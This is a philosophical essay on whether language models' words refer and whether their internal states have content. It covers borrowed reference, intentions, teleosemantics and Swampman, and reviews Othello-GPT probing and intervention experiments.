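Natural history can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because there is no XYZ on Earth for the word to trace back to, but it cannot explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen, which has been present in every river anyone has pointed at and called "water". Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could help, since chemists do not call pure oxygen "water". But chemists also use the word for drinking water, and they apply it more strictly in some experiments than in others. A theory that mentions only causes and history cannot specify which of these uses determine what the word refers to.

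A defender could refuse to answer the question about oxygen, and say that explaining why a word refers to H2O does not require ruling out every alternative. Ostertag thinks this would explain very little, and he seems right. A better reply is to distinguish fixing a reference from passing it on. People had excluded oxygen long before there were language models, probably because they meant the liquid and not one of its ingredients. Luke does not have to exclude Gödel's desk or Peano's left foot for himself. If a model can borrow a word at all, it borrows one whose reference other people have already narrowed down.

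Anyone who gives this reply abandons the simplest version of externalism, because the history must now include what people meant as well as what was in front of them. The reply also leaves open whether borrowing reference requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models had referential intentions, or if reference did not depend on deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

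### Intending to defer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output has meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence for the first premise comes largely from ambiguity. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about that. Most people would judge that what Sita said is false, so her intention must determine which kind of bat her word refers to. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker means for a five-year-old and false if she means for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point applies to every word, because any series of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and a speaker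 has to pick out the conventions of one of them.

The intentions in question can be implicit, just as a child can follow a convention without being able to describe it. A person who has read one false sentence about Peano defers to its writer because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading it and now uses the name to express that concept.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model cannot have even implicit intentions of this kind. Before a model processes text, software breaks it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. These divisions are efficient but often do not match units of meaning. Models of the same design can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing inside a model indicates that its numbers stand for language. The model learns to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about tokens. Finally, they say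 that "bat" has the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it refers to an animal or sports equipment, so no internal state could determine which one the model means.

The claim about "bat" is true only at the start of processing. Such a model then repeatedly adjusts each token's vector based on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study by Andy Coenen and colleagues (2019) of an older model, BERT, in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. So a model can have internal states that differ between animals and sports equipment and that affect what it prints next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour, and these states meet at least part of that description. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the states represent patterns among words, not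 bats. But then their argument depends on what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, which is the original question about content.

The point about proteins and brain scans also proves less than it seems to, because people can see and hear even though nothing in a single nerve impulse indicates whether it carries information about light or sound.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case that supports the view that models borrow reference. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and passes this on, without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They accept that her report refers to whatever the speaker was referring to. They consider such cases rare among people, but if models borrow reference at all, most of their words might refer in this way. The objection would then be that a model, unlike Sita, does not defer to other speakers.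 Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some very light intention to follow the community's use may be necessary. They leave open whether models have it and warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

If models' outputs mean nothing, it is surprising that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words, choose the interpretation that makes them most useful, and often end up with true beliefs. This account is coherent, but it oddly implies that if a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we can call the sentence false only under the interpretation a reader has chosen.

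The premise about intentions is plausible for people, and nobody has shown that models have any intention to defer. But the argument that they lack such intentions relies on a description of models that omits most of the processing between input and output, so the confident conclusion in the title is premature.

### Words other than names

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy share the worry about truth. They think the public needs to be able to say that a model's biography of Peano contains a mistake, and they at first accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for names and for natural kinds such as water. But they object that most words don't work this way. The history of "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" leads back to concepts in people's minds, not to an object that anyone could have pointed at. Words like "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and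 where, and it is unclear where a language model is.

Koch partly answers this objection by extending his argument to words like "money", "woman" and "point guard", a position in basketball. The philosopher Sally Haslanger holds that people can introduce a word with a few examples and apply it to everything of the same type, and that there are objective types in society as well as in nature. "Democracy" might work this way, with some states as the examples. "Love" is harder, and "here" clearly does not fit, but nobody borrows the reference of "here" from other people. Luke has to supply it himself by being somewhere. The objection therefore limits how much reference a model could borrow, but does not show that it borrows none. The limit is serious because a great many ordinary sentences contain a pronoun or otherwise depend on the situation.

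Baggio and Murphy then make a more radical objection, which seems to withdraw their earlier concession. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what is in people's heads, and they hold that only people refer, not words. Luke's message and the ants' tracks give a reader the same information, but we suspect that Luke had an intention. A model's text can still be about electrons, in the sense that it has the same subject as it would if a person had written it, and this is enough for us to check whether it is right. It is not obvious how much disagreement remains. Mandelkern and Linzen never claimed that the model refers, and if its text can be wrong about Peano, they have most of what they wanted, even if it is not called reference.

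Other internalists are more optimistic about models than many externalists are. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning consists in relations among concepts, which a model can learn from text without contact with the world. Anders Søgaard extends this to all expressions, arguing that the arrangement of vectors in a model closely resembles the arrangement of things in perceptual and physical spaces. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a structure can have many interpretations. For example, the logical rules for "and" also describe an electronic gate that switches on only when both inputs are on. Twin Earth raises the same problem for "water", since Oscar and his counterpart draw the same inferences about different liquids. Relations among words might be enough for inferential competence, but they do not seem to determine what the words refer to.

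### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that if reference requires an intention and the model has none, the people who built it can provide one. Its author shares a first name and an e-mail account with his son, and both receive messages from their bank headed "Message for SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind, because the general intentions of the bank's staff, programmers and customers are enough. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth when it works as its designers intended. The essay argues that ChatGPT's designers built it to produce true and relevant sentences, so its sentences can also be true or false.

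He rejects Koch's account of how this comes about. He thinks a model uses its training texts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences, much as someone might use books by Kant and A. J. Ayer to count how often philosophers write "and". What Kant meant makes no difference to the count. The author supports this partly with ChatGPT's own description of how it works. That is weak evidence, although he explains that the program is repeating public documentation rather than examining its own workings. In any case, Koch agrees that models train by predicting the next token, but the two disagree about whether that process is a suitable link in a chain of reference.

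Designers' intentions probably cannot replace the chain. The bank has a form on which each Samuel wrote his name, and the thermostat has a sensor. The people who built ChatGPT never considered most of the names it uses. They may have intended it to use names correctly, but what counts as correct for "Peano" depends on how other people use the name, and the model gets this from its training text. The author comes close to saying so himself. He thinks that an accidental duplicate of a model, which had never trained on anything people wrote, would not state truths. His proposal works better as an addition to Koch's, because it explains why a system without intentions might still count as following human usage. (Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for a similar function in the training itself, whatever the designers had in mind.)

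### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which transmit what people know without knowing anything themselves. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald examine a version of this view they call bibliotechnism, on which models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, any meaning in the models' output must come from meaning that people put into the training data.

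Copied words routinely inherit their reference from the original. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of the book. This is true even of a copy made by accident, such as when a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier. But a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how new text could inherit its meaning.

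They begin with a very simple program that picks single words at random from its data. Each word refers, because the program copied it from a writer who used it to refer. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words would be in that order only by luck. A second program takes a sentence from its data and replaces the name with another, to give "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They conclude that new text can inherit meaning when the process that produces it is sensitive to the right features of the data. The feature they propose is intelligibility, which means that somebody could understand the text by following the conventions of the language. Grammar alone is not enough, since "You apply the toy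 and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Roughly, a model is sensitive to intelligibility if it would produce intelligible text from intelligible data and gibberish from gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models pass this test. They imagine a language, English*, with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would have the same settings and print the same words as one trained on English, so they conclude that it cannot be sensitive to what the words mean. This seems to miss the point of the test, because speakers of English* would understand their texts and the model's output just as well as we understand ours. A photocopier would also make identical copies of a page in either language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that such copies usually have a meaning because they preserve the meaning of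 the original. The English* example fits externalism rather well, because two systems with the same internal organisation would be printing words with different meanings.

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism has a harder problem, which is that models sometimes make up a name for something new. No writer has used the name for that thing, so it can't inherit its reference from human writing. If the name does refer, the model is behaving more like a librarian, who can name things, than like a library.

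### A card game called Tollamy

Suppose a user asks a language model to invent a card game for two players. The model sets out some rules and names the game Tollamy, a word no one has used before. It adds that a round of Tollamy takes ten minutes.

The natural history that connects "Peano" with Peano doesn't explain how "Tollamy" refers. Later uses of "Tollamy" in the conversation go back to the first one, but something has to make the first one refer. Koch could answer that the model fixed the reference by description. Kripke allowed people to do this, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do the same. The words "card" and "player" would have borrowed their reference from human use, and together they would describe one particular game. Ostertag's problem about oxygen would not arise, because the description makes clear that Tollamy is the game and not the pack of cards. But Koch's substitute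 for an intention was training that keeps a model's words in line with earlier use, and "Tollamy" has no earlier use. He would have to say that a model can fix a reference just by following the pattern in which people introduce names.

The view that relies on designers' intentions can more easily account for the name "Tollamy". The developers built the model to produce usable names on request, though none of them thought of this one. A bank's software can likewise generate an account number that nobody chose, and the number still refers to the account.

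According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the word "Tollamy" means nothing when the model prints it as the name of a card game. The user takes it as a name, and when she suggests a game of Tollamy to her sister, she has the intention needed for her word to refer. On this view, the user named the game, not the model. Baggio and Murphy could say that the model's text is about a card game, because the same text from a person would be, while denying that the model or its words refer to one. Bender and Koller would presumably say that the model can't connect the name with two people at a table, just as the octopus in their thought experiment can't connect "coconut" with a coconut.

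A bibliotechnist can agree that "Tollamy" did not refer to anything until the user took it up. If she insists that it referred from the start, she has to give up the claim that models only pass on what they receive. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the problem would be solved by interpretationism, the view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. If the model keeps using "Tollamy" for the same game and objects when the user confuses it with rummy, the simplest explanation may be that it meant to name the game. In this sense, a system can have intentions without being conscious or intelligent. Searle would not accept this, since he said he would stop attributing thoughts even to a perfectly humanlike robot once he learned it ran on a program.

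Coined names make up little of what models write, and the descriptions that introduce them consist mostly of existing words. If those words had no reference, the description of Tollamy would not pick out a game, and the model's intention to name one would hardly matter. The Tollamy example is therefore weak evidence against borrowed reference. It mainly challenges the stronger view that models can only borrow reference.

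### How little a borrower needs to know

If a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, very little follows about whether the model understands it. Luke can refer to Peano even if his only belief about him is false. The words that Lederman and Mahowald's simple program picks at random also refer, and so does the "Shakespeare" on a photocopy, though photocopiers understand nothing. We credit Luke with understanding the message he sends because he knows what a proof is and would infer that Peano was a mathematician, and he did not get these abilities from the name's history.

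Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and suppose that it is as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. We can extend the example by supposing that the accidental text matches the human text letter for letter, so that both models end up with the same settings. They then have the same causal topology and answer every question in the same way. An externalist should say that "Peano" refers to Peano when the Wikipedia model prints it and to nothing when the ant-trail model does. In the earlier notation, C changes while T stays the same. Borrowed reference is therefore a relational property that, like sunburn, depends on the past.

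No test of the two models' answers could reveal this difference. If understanding a word means being able to define it, reason with it and answer questions about it, both models understand "Peano" equally well or badly. If it means grasping the word's content, the model trained on ant trails may have nothing to grasp, and only the other model is a candidate for understanding the name. Borrowed reference would then be necessary for understanding a name but far from sufficient, as the photocopier shows.

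If language models borrow reference from human writers, people could say that a model is wrong about Peano, and not merely that its words are false on some reading. Borrowed reference would also answer the objection that a model cannot understand anything because its words are not about anything. Critics would then have to show that the model lacks some ability, and could no longer rely on the fact that it has only been exposed to text.

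A model trained only on text may also differ from the emulated brain in what its words refer to. A lifelong inhabitant of the simulated town has the organisation of a human brain, but its word "rain" refers to virtual rain. The model's "rain" may refer to the rain that falls on Leeds, even though the model has nothing like that organisation. If the town library contained human books, the inhabitant could learn the word from both the books and the puddles outside, and might never notice that they concerned different things. It could then read in a chemistry textbook that water contains oxygen, which is true of the water the textbook is about, and wrongly conclude that the puddles contain oxygen.

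## Whether a history of selection gives internal states their content

The words a language model prints may refer to things because people used them to refer to those things, but the same may be true of the words on a photocopy. The case that a model understands anything would be stronger if the internal states that lead it to print "rain" were themselves about rain. The best-developed argument that these states could be about rain is based on how they came to exist.

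### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990, Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He illustrated it with someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters.

Harnad's own solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system would need representations that preserve the shapes objects project onto its sensors, and others that pick out the features distinguishing one category from another. Once the system had connected "horse" and "stripes" to things it could recognise, it could learn "zebra" from a description.

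A language model works with vectors instead of symbols, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the characters in the dictionary, but they still seem to relate only to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the vectors in some models already relate to things in the world. Their argument relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories in which a state's content depends on what selection or training fitted it to indicate.

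### A stuck fuel gauge

In an old car, a float in the tank rises with the fuel and moves a needle on the dashboard. The needle carries information about the fuel, as smoke does about fire, in the sense that the two reliably go together because one causes the other. That might seem enough for the needle's position to be about the fuel.

Suppose the float sticks and the needle stays at half when the tank is empty. The driver will say the gauge is wrong. But the needle's position still correlates reliably with the height of the float, and also with the condition that either the tank is half full or the float has stuck at the half-full height. If the position were about whatever it reliably correlates with, it could be about either of these, and then it would be correct. On a theory that appeals only to information, every misreading is therefore an accurate reading of something else.

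A fuel gauge can be wrong because its manufacturer put it there to indicate fuel. Nobody manufactured the brain, so a theory of thought needs another source for standards of correctness. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau found one in biology in the mid-1980s, when, according to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, most attempts to explain mental content relied on physical correlation. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but animals have hearts today because past hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform it. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and animals have these cells because responding to edges helped earlier animals survive. When the cells respond to an edge that isn't there, as in some visual illusions, they misrepresent.

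Most versions of the theory add that the system must use the information. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call is about leopards because running up a tree is the right thing to do when there is a leopard. A call's content depends on what the hearers do with it as well as on what causes the caller to make it.

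### Five kinds of grounding

People who discuss whether language models are "grounded" often mean different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, as "rain" is connected to rain.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of sight, sound, touch or movement, such as the look of drops on a window.
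- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "cloud" and "wet".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they are using a word in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database of rainfall records.

They take the referential kind as basic because each of the others connects a representation only to further representations. Linking the word "rain" to a visual image doesn't explain what makes the image an image of rain, and what the entries in the database represent also needs explaining. They allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words.

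This also counts against Harnad's solution. He could reply that sensors differ from databases because objects act on them directly. That is true, but the fuel gauge also has a causal connection with an object, and that wasn't enough to explain error. His more serious disagreement concerns learning from words. He accepts that people ground many words indirectly, through descriptions of what others have experienced, but thinks this works only for someone who has already grounded enough words directly. A language model starts with no directly grounded words.

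### What training selects

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state inside a model is about something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about a world they perceive and act in, so their text carries information about it, and a model's states can carry the same information indirectly. Even word order helps, since people tend to report events in the order they happened. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend entirely on what others have said and written. Harnad's point about learning shows that this comparison is imperfect, because those people have handled other metals. But the first condition requires only information, which can be indirect.

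The second condition is harder to meet because the immediate function of a model's states is to predict the next fragment of text, and whether a prediction is right depends on the text, not on what the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a further function that the states perform by predicting text. Their main example comes from the later stage of training, in which developers reward the answers that people prefer. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model to make such answers more probable. The states that persist are those that help the model produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world outside the text. If the model later gives the wrong date for a battle, some of its states have failed at their function, like the gauge with the stuck float.

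Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument about the initial training on text. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so keeping track of the situation is more efficient than memorising the descriptions. Training might therefore favour states that track what the text is about. This seems to have happened in a model trained only on lists of moves in a board game. They expect it only in limited areas, because most conversation lacks the fixed rules and pieces of a game.

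The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that later training is a relatively marginal procedure and that models are already impressive without it, so he finds it odd that it should determine whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and content are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and do nothing very impressive. This seems right, but it means that two models could write equally good paragraphs about rain while only one had any state about rain.

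*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more damaging objection, which accepts teleosemantics but disputes what the training selects. On this view, the initial training produces states that represent which words occur together, and the later training redirects them towards what people believe, even when those beliefs are false. If most of the judges think lightning never strikes the same place twice, they will prefer an answer that repeats this, and the procedure will strengthen whatever states produced it.

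Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once one treats theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be a good answer when two descriptions of a state explain the same behaviour equally well. Here the two descriptions predict different behaviour, because a model that tracked lightning would give a different answer from one that tracked opinions about it. But developers also reward answers that a computer can check. If they rewarded forecasts that matched the next day's reading from the rain gauge in Leeds, nobody's opinion about the weather would affect the result. One could still say that the model had learned to track the gauge rather than the rain. This doubt is weaker in the case of evolution, because an animal that responds perfectly to signs of food still starves if there is no food.

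### Cameras, robots and training in a virtual room

If content depends on selection, attaching a camera to a model does not by itself give its states new content. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They are unnecessary if training on text can meet both conditions. To show that they are insufficient, the paper discusses CLIP, a system that learned to match photographs with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear reason why rewarding correct matches would select states for tracking anything beyond what the matching required. In a robot called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps that other software carries out. Nobody trained that language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the apple had no influence on which of the model's states survived.

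An early version of the paper contrasts these systems with a program that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The program learned names for unfamiliar objects, such as "dax", by looking at the objects, and received a reward when it followed an instruction to pick up a dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière had little doubt that its states were about the virtual objects. The same reasoning suggests that someone who has always lived in the simulated town thinks about virtual rain.

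In a post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that some recent robots are more like Hill's program than like SayCan. The robots' developers train a single model on images, language, the positions of the robot's limbs and records of its movements, so at least some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that the contents of a model's states may not correspond to human concepts, because its training is so different from a human life. A state that leads a model to print "rain" might then track something people have no word for.

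None of this is a theory of understanding, as Coelho Mollo and Millière say. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it may be necessary for understanding but not sufficient, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest it could be a crucial step. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that a system can understand without having states that are about the world. If such states are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, finding out whether a model's states are about rain would not settle whether the model understands rain.

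### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, rearranges its molecules into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks away and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his internal states has a history of selection. Teleosemantics implies that when he first looks up and seems to think that it is raining, his thought has no content.

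Many philosophers find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who want a scientific account of the mind. The main reason they gave for not accepting teleosemantics was Swampman. Papineau replies that the theory is a discovery about what representation is, like the discovery that water is H2O. Someone who feels that XYZ is really water doesn't refute chemistry. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence for teleosemantics, which is much weaker than the evidence that water is H2O.

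Fred Dretske tried to change the intuition itself. He imagined a whirlwind assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The new car has something that looks like a fuel gauge, but nobody put it there to indicate fuel, so Dretske holds that it does not represent how much fuel is in the tank. If the needle is stuck at half in both cars, Dretske's gauge is broken, but it is hard to say what the other needle is failing to do. Lalor's *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998) makes the same point about a man who has a heart attack just as a duplicate of him appears. Both clutch their chests, but on the teleosemantic view only the man has something wrong with him, because only his heart is supposed to pump.

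I doubt many readers will feel as sure about the duplicate's heart as about the needle.

Swampman is in pain and about to die, and this seems bad for him whatever his history. A needle has no interests, so the car may be a poor comparison for him.

Other replies allow Swampman some kind of mental life. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* compares the brain to a machine that makes small plastic models from moulds of objects. A model of a hat represents that hat because the hat served as its template. Davidson's house likewise served as a template for structures in his brain. Swampman's brain has the same structures, but the house was not their template, so they don't represent it, just as a rock of the same shape would not. He can still use them to find the kitchen, as a hiker could use the rock. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* therefore proposes crediting him with "pragmatic" content. On this view,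 he has perceptions, beliefs and desires, and we can explain what he does in much the usual way, but his beliefs are not strictly true or false.

Lalor thinks that Swampman can quickly acquire real content. Suppose a fly is buzzing around Swampman when he appears. His states are not about the fly at first, but a moment later he is following it with his eyes and waving it away, and he would stop if it left. Lalor argues that the states controlling Swampman's hand are by then about the fly. If Swampman were instead moved from planet to planet too fast to complete a single act of perception, Lalor thinks his states would have no content. Millikan and Karen Neander hold the much stricter view that learning depends on capacities that evolution has shaped, so Swampman cannot even begin to learn and acquires only replicas of beliefs.

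Coelho Mollo and Millière don't side completely with either view. They imagine an untrained language model whose random initial settings happen to match those of a trained model exactly. Its states have no content, but even brief training would begin to give them some. They also imagine a model that has had only the initial training on text but ends up, by coincidence, with the same settings as a model that was also trained on human preferences. Its states have whatever content the initial training can provide, but lack the content that the other model gets from training on human preferences.

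### A random emulation and a copied one

Suppose a fault in a data centre fills a computer's memory at random and happens to produce an emulation identical to the one technicians made from Nora's brain. Both emulations start up at the same window in the simulated town, and both go through the activity of thinking that it is raining.

If the copied Nora keeps the content of the original's thoughts, her thought is about real rain, and so it is false. The random emulation's thought is about nothing, so it is neither true nor false. The two have the same causal topology and the same present surroundings, so only their histories can explain the difference. Lalor's view also has the curious consequence that the random emulation could begin to think about the virtual rain almost at once, because it has no earlier content to displace, whereas the copied Nora might need years.

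Copying may not preserve a history of selection. On the template account, one could argue that the emulation represents Nora's brain rather than the rain, since the technicians scanned her brain. But a photograph of a photograph of Nora is normally still a picture of Nora. The technicians also wanted to preserve the states that had helped her get around in the world, much as reproduction passes on hearts that pump. So it seems reasonable to say that the copied states inherit their functions, although the theory was designed for organisms and does not clearly settle the matter.

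Like the models trained on Wikipedia and on ant trails, the two emulations would give the same answers to any question. Only someone who thinks understanding requires content has a reason to say the random emulation lacks understanding, and even they may have to change their mind after the emulation has spent an afternoon looking out of the window.

### Structure without history

A rival theory explains content by structural correspondence, and philosophers have applied it to language models. In its simplest version, a system represents whatever its internal relations mirror. A map of Leeds represents the city because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places. If the relations among a model's states matched the relations among clouds, rain and rivers, the states could represent these things regardless of how they arose. Swampman and the random emulation would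 then have content as soon as they existed.

The mathematician Max Newman raised the main difficulty in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Let R be a relation between the members of a set of internal states. Take any other set with the same number of members, such as the spoons in a drawer, and pair each state x with a different spoon h(x). Define a relation R′ that holds between h(x) and h(y) exactly when R holds between x and y. The spoons then have the same structure as the states. Since nothing restricts what counts as a relation, any set with enough members has a relation that matches R. If shared structure were enough for representation, the states would represent the spoons as well as they represent the weather.

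One way to avoid this is to count only relations that matter independently of the pairing, such as distances or causal connections. This excludes the relation between the spoons, which exists only because somebody defined it to fit. But it doesn't distinguish real rain from virtual rain in a perfect simulation, or H2O from XYZ, because the causal relations match in each case.

A more demanding version of the theory also requires the system to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. A walker uses the distances on a map to reach the station, and she gets there because they match the distances in Leeds. The spoons play no part in her success. This version makes content depend partly on surroundings again, and it creates a problem for a model that works only with text. If the model's task is to continue a text, a correspondence with other text might explain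 its success just as well as a correspondence with the weather. A defender has to show that the model performs tasks whose success depends on the weather itself.

A 2026 proposal about "referential profiles" challenges the other half of the teleosemantic account, the causal connection, by arguing that a causal connection to an object is not enough to explain reference. Rain has influenced both the rust on a gate and the use of the word "rain", but the rust does not refer to anything. Teleosemanticists can agree, since the rust was not selected for carrying information about rain. The objection is a bigger problem for the view that a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano simply because its use goes back to him. Luke's case seems to show that reference requires very little else, since he had read only one false sentence about Peano. But Luke also took "Peano" to be a person's name, could ask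 his teacher about him and would have accepted a correction, so even his case involves more than a causal connection.

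## Experiments on text-trained models and studies of blind people

A theory of content cannot settle by itself whether a language model has any state that is about rain. Researchers also have to look inside trained models for states that vary with what the text describes, and test whether those states affect what the model writes. The most informative experiments concern things a system has never perceived, such as the board in a game when its training data contained only lists of moves, or the position of a city that appeared in the data only as a name. Psychologists have asked a similar question about people born blind, who learn about colour without seeing it.

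### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Black and white take turns placing a disc so that it traps a line of the other player's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves records only the squares where the players put their discs. To know which moves are legal, one has to work out each disc's current colour, which may have changed several times.

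Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start, and its task was to predict the next word. Nothing in the data indicated that the words stood for squares, that some squares were next to others or that there were two players. One version was trained on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17 per cent.

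Memorisation does not explain these results. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that began with it, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. The copy still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on games that were not in its training data.

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from the numbers inside a network partway through its calculation, in this case whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so the probes could not have reached their accuracy without the network's training.

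These probes were nonlinear, so they could combine the numbers in complicated ways. Linear probes, which only add up the numbers with different weights, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced these errors to how the network represents the board. The network predicts the moves of both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that counts as "mine" is therefore black on one turn and white on the next. To recover its colour, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy reached 99.6 per cent.

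### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing the network's internal record of the board would change the moves it predicted. They took a partly finished game, chose one square, and adjusted the numbers inside the network until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They did not change the list of moves. If the network relied on its record of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

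It did so almost every time. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move the network predicted, and each legal move it left out, as an error. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left it alone and judged its predictions by the altered board. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. Since no legal game contains these positions, the network cannot have learned what to do in them from games that did.

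Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simple addition. If x is the list of numbers at some point in the network and d is the direction that their probe associates with "mine", they replaced x with x + αd, where α sets the size of the push. This made an opponent's disc count as the player's own, with an average of 0.10 errors. They also erased a disc by pushing in the direction for "empty", which gave 0.02 errors.

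### How much of the board the network has

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sets out the usual account of these results, in which the network updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has the correct legal moves at an earlier stage of processing than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end. Few squares are still empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. Changing the network's record of the board still changed its moves in late positions, so it seems to use both the record and the shortcut.

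Later work suggests that the record itself is untidy. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the network appears to have learned many local rules, some of which conflict, and to combine their results. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that was trained on a million Othello games and then trained further to write out the board. In one example, the board it produced contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The paper suggests that such models may tend to group boards by their legal moves instead of telling every board apart.

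This is consistent with the probe results. A probe could not identify 99.6 per cent of the squares if the network recorded only the legal moves. But the network could record the whole board and still treat two boards alike when it learned a new task, if the difference between them had never mattered to its predictions. This is roughly what one would expect if training selects states because they help predict moves.

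In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven other language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of computer-generated games, all seven produced illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Prior training on ordinary language did not help much, and often made performance worse when there were few games to learn from.

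Yuan and Søgaard also found that they could map the internal states of one model onto those of another with high accuracy. They count this as a counterexample to Harnad's claim that symbols need grounding in something other than symbols. The evidence seems weaker than that, because all the models learned from the same lists of moves. Their agreement shows that they arrived at similar structures, but it doesn't show what those structures are about.

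Millière and Buckner think Othello-GPT has a world model in a minimal sense, because the relations among its states match those on the board and its success depends on the match. Some cognitive scientists reserve "world model" for something a system can use to try out possible futures, as a player does when she thinks three moves ahead. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this.

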